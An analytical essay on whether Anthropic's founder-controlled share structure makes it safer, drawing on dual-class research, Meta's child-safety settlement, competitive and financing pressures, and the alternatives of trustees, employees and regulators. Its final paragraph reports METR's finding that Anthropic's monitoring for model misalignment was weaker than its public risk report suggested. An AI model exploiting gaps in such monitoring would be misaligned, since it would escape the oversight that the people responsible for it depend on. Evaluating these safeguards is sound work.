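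These studies provide little evidence about a founders' share like Anthropic's. Insiders in the older samples typically owned about 40% of their companies, and the discount Cremers and colleagues found appeared when the average stake was still about a third. The inequality predicts much greater distortions at 2%, but few public companies have had a founder with so little stock and so secure a majority of the votes. Adams and Ferreira reviewed the evidence in 2008 and again in 2026, and called it inconclusive both times.

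### Harm to people outside the company

Even a perfect study of returns would not measure how a company affects people who own no shares. A share price reflects the money that investors expect the company to earn for them. If a company harms its customers or neighbours and never has to pay for it, the harm does not lower the share price, and the money saved by being careless may raise it.

Suppose a decision would earn Tern $200 million and do $1 billion of damage to people outside the company. If no fines or lawsuits followed, the shares would gain $200 million in value, and a researcher would record the decision as a success. If the founders refused, the researcher would record a $200 million loss to shareholders and might conclude that the founders wanted a private benefit, such as admiration.

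Courts and regulators can make a company pay for the damage, but usually only in part and years later. Meta's shareholders will bear the cost of its settlement of up to $18 billion over children's safety. Studies that measured returns before the settlement would not include that cost, and the amount may not match the harm the children suffered. Past returns also can't predict a rare disaster that has not happened yet.

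Research on company law has the same gap. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) notes that people commonly think company law deals with managers who serve themselves at shareholders' expense. Adams and Ferreira list the effects of founders' power beyond their own companies among the unanswered research questions. A study of those effects would have to compare accidents, injuries or pollution at companies with and without founder control, and again allow for founders choosing the structure.

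## Does founder control make an AI lab safer?

Share returns cannot show whether founder control protects people who own no shares, so the claim that it does rests on an argument and a few real cases. The argument starts with a remark Dario Amodei made at the Nasdaq on the day Anthropic's stock began trading. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), he said there was "a gigantic difference" between how AI will go if people pay little attention to safety and how it will go if they are obsessed with it. If he is right, it matters a great deal who can overrule a developer that is obsessed with safety.

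Anthropic's filing and the general defence of founder control supply the rest. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Safety sometimes costs profit.
2. Public shareholders would resist paying that cost.
3. Founders with secure control would accept it.
4. Nobody else who might hold control would do better.

If all four are true, founder control makes the company safer than the alternatives would, but the argument fails if any one of them is false. For example, if safety never cost profit, investors would have no reason to object to it, and the founders would not need protection from investors. Even if all four are true, founders who are willing to give up profit for safety may misjudge what is dangerous.

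### Products that Anthropic gave up or limited

Anthropic's main examples of putting safety ahead of revenue are its decision not to build image and video generators and its limits on access to Mythos Preview.

The image and video example is weak evidence of concern for safety. As quoted in Ya Libnan's copy of the Reuters story, the filing says that Anthropic wanted to direct its computing power "toward our research and safety priorities", and research includes making Claude more capable. A company short of chips might skip a crowded market and concentrate on its best-selling product even if it didn't care about safety.

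The limits on Mythos Preview are better evidence, because Anthropic had already built the model and could have sold it more widely. But caution may also have been good business, since Anthropic could have faced lawsuits, angry customers and new laws if criminals had used the model to break into hospitals or banks.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain as good business. The company asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But the dispute concerns how a customer uses a model, not whether the model is safe to release.

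In the filing, Anthropic also describes AI capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing" at the company, which is in tension with the first premise. If they always were, a board that cared only about profit would choose safety anyway, and the founders' special votes would not be needed to protect it. Since Anthropic also warns that it may act against investors' financial interests, it presumably means that the two usually go together, in which case founder control would matter for safety only when they don't.

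Amodei described one possible exception in an interview with CNBC. He compared recent progress in AI to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and can now go 200, and said Anthropic had in effect decided to drive at 90 and use the surplus for "building the model in the right way" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). By that account, the company gives up most of the extra speed, which would be a large sacrifice. But it would still be going 50% faster than before, and outsiders cannot check any of the three numbers.

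Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who is often critical of the company, writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that it sometimes does admirable things "at substantial cost" and at other times does deeply disappointing things. So the first premise is probably true, but the known sacrifices are small compared with holding back a leading model for a year while competitors sell theirs.

### Meta's shareholders and children's safety

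Meta is a counterexample to the claim that shareholders would resist paying for safety. For years, some of its shareholders pressed at annual meetings for more attention to children's safety. The company, in which Mark Zuckerberg holds 60.8% of the votes, resisted.

State governments got further, reaching a settlement with Meta on 26 August 2026, about a week into a trial (Cobb, 2026, *Meta Settles Landmark Child Safety Case for Up to $17 Billion*). *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) gives a maximum of $17.1 billion, while *Statement on Meta’s Landmark Settlement with the US Government* (Stonelake, 2026) counts 47 states and gives a maximum of $18 billion over ten years.

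Stonelake, a former Meta marketing director who became a whistleblower, cares more about the changes to the products. Meta agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers, restrictions at night, fewer notifications during school and sleeping hours, and stronger age checks. It had always disputed that its products' design contributed to harm.

At Meta, the outside shareholders who spoke up wanted more caution than Zuckerberg did, but they could not outvote him. Suppose 60% of the outside votes, which made up 39.2% of the total, had backed a child-safety proposal that he opposed. The proposal would have received 23.5% of all votes (0.6 × 39.2%), which would have looked like a heavy defeat despite majority support among the outside votes.

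Other shareholders also pay most of any settlement. Zuckerberg owns 13.5% of Meta, so his part of an $18 billion settlement is about $2.4 billion, and theirs is about $15.6 billion. In *A flawed system and one man's hubris cost Meta shareholders $17 billion*, Behar (2026) blames both Zuckerberg and the system that lets him ignore other investors.

Defenders of founder control can answer that the people who file such proposals are not typical investors. The shareholders who supported them may also have been thinking about money, because harm to children was likely to lead to lawsuits. Meta's resistance was also not obviously a financial mistake. Behar notes that the plaintiffs' models put the damages in the trillions. If the true figure were just $1 trillion, Meta would pay less than 2% of it, and a shareholder who cared only about money might conclude that years of resistance had been worth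 it.

The case is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that founder control favours safety than against the idea that investors favour profit. A secure voting majority protected a founder who was less cautious than some of his shareholders. It is unclear whether most of those shareholders would have paid for safety that brought them no financial benefit.

### Investors and very large disasters

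Investors have less reason to be careful about a disaster too large for the company to pay for. Suppose releasing a model would add $20 billion to Anthropic's value but carried a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, about $1.5 trillion, so their expected loss is at most $15 billion. On average, they would gain about $5 billion from a release that does $100 billion of expected damage.

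This is the best support for the second premise, and nothing in the Meta case contradicts it. Large index funds are a partial exception because they own shares in nearly every big company and would lose money on all of them if one caused a catastrophe. But to act on that risk, a fund would need to know that a particular model was dangerous, and Anthropic's managers would find out long before its investors did.

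The founders' shares give them the same bad incentive that other shareholders have, so a founder who cared only about the value of those shares would also release the model. Their financial stake therefore doesn't support the argument for founder control, which depends on the founders caring about people outside the company.

Anthropic's investors have not yet faced this choice. They paid $83 a share, above the expected range, after the company warned that it might put other goals ahead of their returns. They may be willing to pay for safety, or they may expect it to cost very little. Huamani writes that the company now faces pressure from shareholders to extract profits from its technology.

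The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Mowshowitz, however, calculates from the accounts that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Either way, investors are much more used to waiting while a company spends heavily to grow than while one gives up growth because its product might be dangerous.

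### A small stake makes caution cheaper too

A founder with a small stake loses little when a decision harms the company, whether the decision is selfish or generous. Suppose delaying a dangerous model would cost Anthropic's shareholders $10 billion. Each founder owns about 1.75% of the company, so each would lose about $175 million. After giving away 80% of their shares, each would lose $35 million. A founder willing to pay up to $100 million to avoid the danger would therefore release the model now but delay it after giving away the shares.

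Because the gifts shrink the founders' stake, founders also lose less money if a selfish decision, such as rushing out a model to beat a rival, lowers the share price. A smaller stake reduces the influence of money on both conscientious and selfish decisions and leaves more to the founders' conscience and ambition, so it does not make them safer or more reckless in general.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety and have pledged most of their wealth to charity, which is some evidence about their motives. But Huamani reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The accusation is more serious coming from a former employee than from a competitor, but one resignation is little evidence of what most of the staff believe.

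In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argued that company leaders have little incentive to help workers, customers or the public at shareholders' expense, because their own rewards depend on shareholder value. Promises to these groups therefore tend to fail. In the podcast interview *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) talks with Tallarita about the filing and what could make a commitment to safety last when it is "in stark tension with profit".

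Anthropic's founders partly escape the problem that Bebchuk and Tallarita described. Shareholders cannot dismiss them, and the founders have promised to give away most of the stock that would otherwise reward them for chasing profit. But they have no strong incentive to forgo profit, since a founder who holds back a profitable model gains only the approval of people who agree with the decision.

### Pressures that votes cannot stop

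Founder control protects Anthropic from its shareholders, but other companies can still push it to move faster. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will not act alone on most of "Pacing the Frontier", its plan to slow the development of the most capable models. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants the rest of the plan to apply to the whole industry. He also says that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

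This is a serious problem for the third premise. If the founders refuse to slow down because competitors would overtake them, it makes little difference that shareholders cannot force them to speed up. Anthropic amended a core safety principle amid growing competition before it had any public shareholders. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. In her view, Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from present systems, such as that caused by ordinary chatbot errors.

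Anthropic also needs a great deal of money. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that the filing lists $417 billion of future leases for computing power and infrastructure. Mowshowitz estimates that the company's computing commitments total roughly $800 billion and that it had $131 billion on hand before the IPO. Even with the money from the November share sales, it has less than a third of what it has committed to spend.

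The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, and at that rate Anthropic would take about twelve years to bring in $800 billion. Its commitments therefore make sense only if it keeps growing quickly. Even if the founders won every shareholder vote on a long pause, the company might be unable to pay for the computers it had ordered.

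Shareholders can also influence the company without voting. If they sell, the share price falls. Employees who receive much of their pay in stock may then leave for a rival, and the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that fundraising and competition shape Anthropic's decisions more than its formal governance does. It also finds no clear account of how the company would decide to stop building larger models. The second criticism is more useful because Anthropic could fix the problem. A rule that specifies in advance which test results would stop a project is easier to enforce than a general promise to be careful.

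Defenders reasonably reply that if Anthropic stopped alone, a less careful company might take the lead, and the world would be no safer. They think the founders should keep up with their rivals while pressing for an agreement that slows everyone. Founder control could help because the founders could commit Anthropic to such an agreement without fearing that angry investors would elect directors to break it. This benefit is narrower than the one originally claimed, and it depends on rivals agreeing.

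### Who else could hold control

The claim that nobody would do better than the founders is a comparison, so it depends on the other candidates.

| Who would hold control | Financial stake in Anthropic | Knowledge of its models | Who can replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | About 12% of the company | Firsthand | They name their own successors |
| Trustees | None | What the company and their directors tell them | The trustees themselves |
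| Public shareholders | Whatever they have invested | What the company publishes | Anyone who buys their shares |
| Employees | Stock, options and their jobs | Firsthand | The company's managers |
| Regulators | None | What the law lets them demand | Elected governments |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the founders' most direct rival for control. Its trustees must use their powers to make the company combine profit with its mission, as the trust's lawyers explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The founders have no such duty when they vote the Class F share, but they know far more about AI than the trustees.

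If Anthropic had gone public with the trust but without Class F, the trust would still elect four of the seven directors. Investors could elect the other three, but those three could not order the release of a model, and shareholders could not approve a merger that the board refused to propose. The trust alone would therefore prevent most of what defenders of founder control worry about.

Class F votes may protect the trust from investors who want to end it, but they may also help the founders end it. A class of shares whose votes counted only against proposals to remove the trust could have provided the same protection without that risk.

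A stronger trust would bring its own risk. According to Fortune, Fried and Reiter argue that the directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023 harmed both OpenAI's investors and the mission they were supposed to protect, because Altman returned and the directors who cared most about safety left. Trustees with legal power but little support inside the company may do more harm by acting than by waiting.

Employees have firsthand knowledge that trustees lack, and a researcher may notice a dangerous result before any founder does. But most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman during that crisis, and Anthropic's employees, like OpenAI's, own stock that would lose value if the company withheld a model. Employees are probably more useful for giving warnings than for holding a controlling vote. A company can protect people who give warnings without changing its share classes.

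Regulation is the only option in the table that can also slow Anthropic's rivals, so it addresses the competitive pressure that most weakens the case for founder control. It also gives some say to people who own no shares. In the Meta case, states obtained limits on the company's products that shareholders could not get through annual meetings. But this took years of litigation, and by then many of the children had grown up.

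Companies also try to shape the rules that will bind them. Mowshowitz describes a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted, which was stronger in some ways than a proposal already before Congress and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he did not think it was clearly better than passing no bill.

A country can have both founder control and regulation, but within the company, any vote the founders hold is one that the trust or the investors lack. The fourth premise is more convincing as an argument against control by public shareholders than against control by a well-informed trust. Even if the founders are the best available holders of control, they may not be good enough. Mowshowitz makes this point about Anthropic as a whole, which he thinks can be "the best given the alternatives" and still fall short. He calls its safety culture relatively strong but probably inadequate.

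### A few people with power over very capable AI

Even if the founders are careful, an arrangement that stops investors from interfering also lets a very small group make decisions for a company whose products may become extraordinarily powerful. Four people can direct the Class F share today, and two could do so if only three members were left. The Next Web observed before the IPO that the founders' extra votes and the trust both concentrate long-term control at the top.

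Anthropic has long worried about AI falling into authoritarian or nefarious hands, according to a Reuters report published by KSL. A staggered board and a founders' share make it harder for a hostile buyer to take control of the company. They don't protect against the current leaders changing for the worse or choosing a successor who turns out badly.

The founders' defenders can point out that power is more widely spread at Anthropic than at SpaceX, where Elon Musk decides alone. Anthropic's seven founders must find a majority among themselves, the trust elects most of the board, and the company has to obey the law like any other. These limits are real, but several of them depend on the company needing other people.

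OpenAI's employees could bring back Altman because the company was worth little without them. Anthropic plans to have AI do more and more of the work of building AI. If the plan succeeds, the company may need far fewer researchers, and a threat by hundreds of them to resign would do less to sway it. A very profitable company would also need less from investors and lenders. These changes would make it easier for the founders to slow down, but they would also weaken some of the pressures that could stop the founders from doing something terrible.

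That possibility is a reason to settle the formal limits early, while staff and investors still have bargaining power. Secret lists of successors are a poor start toward such limits. An elected official with comparable power would face the voters every few years, and the public would know who was next in line.

People outside the company also have an economic interest in how it behaves. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) points out that people who own no AI stocks would still bear some of the risk if the industry slumped, and raises the effects on jobs and retirement savings. None of these people can vote on the founders' decisions, and most would have no more say if Anthropic gave every share one vote, because that would make the founders answer to investors rather than to the public.

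### What outsiders could watch for

A year without an accident would be weak evidence that founder control makes a lab safer, because careless companies can also go a year without one. Decisions that cost the company money for the sake of safety are better evidence, especially when a rival makes the opposite choice.

| Event | Sign that the arrangement is working | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
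| A rival releases a more capable model | Anthropic finishes its planned safety tests before it responds | Anthropic weakens its safety rules and releases early |
| The trust's directors object to a release | Management waits, and the founders leave the trust alone | The founders begin to remove the trust |
| One of the trust's board seats becomes vacant | The trustees fill it quickly | The seat stays empty for more than four months, as one did in 2026 |
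| An employee warns publicly about safety | The company answers with evidence or changes what it does | More safety researchers leave with the same complaint |

A delay is persuasive only if people can see that the model was ready and that customers wanted it. Anthropic could publish the reason for a delay and an estimate of the lost revenue. It could also state beforehand which results would cause a delay, so that nobody has to rely on its explanation afterwards.

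Shareholder votes will reveal something too, but the headline numbers can mislead. American companies have to report the results within four business days of a meeting. Suppose a proposal at Anthropic passes with 70% of all the votes, that everyone votes, and that the Founder LLC votes in favour as a block. Support among Class A shareholders was then:

(70 − 50.1) / 49.9 = 39.9%

The proposal appears to have won easily, with 70% of the vote, but most Class A votes were against it. If the founders had deadlocked and the LLC had copied the Class A vote, the same 70% would mean that 70% of Class A votes were in favour. For outsiders to tell these cases apart, Anthropic would have to publish either how the LLC voted or the results for each class.

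The first members of the new safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board are Vas Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both are experienced managers, and Narasimhan knows something about deciding whether a product is safe to sell. Adding a member who can judge technical evidence about AI would suggest that Anthropic wants the committee to question its researchers as well as hear from them.

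Much of what matters about a lab's governance will not be public. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies do not have to disclose very much. The trust is even harder to observe. In October, loops noted that the trust did not have to make any public filings, so the trustees could raise a serious objection and withdraw it without outsiders knowing.

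Independent evaluators can see more than the public can. In October, METR, a group that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low in July 2026. METR agreed that it probably was, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it gave less credit to the company's safeguards. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Evaluators who work inside Anthropic could find such gaps sooner, if the company lets them publish their findings and cannot remove them for doing so.
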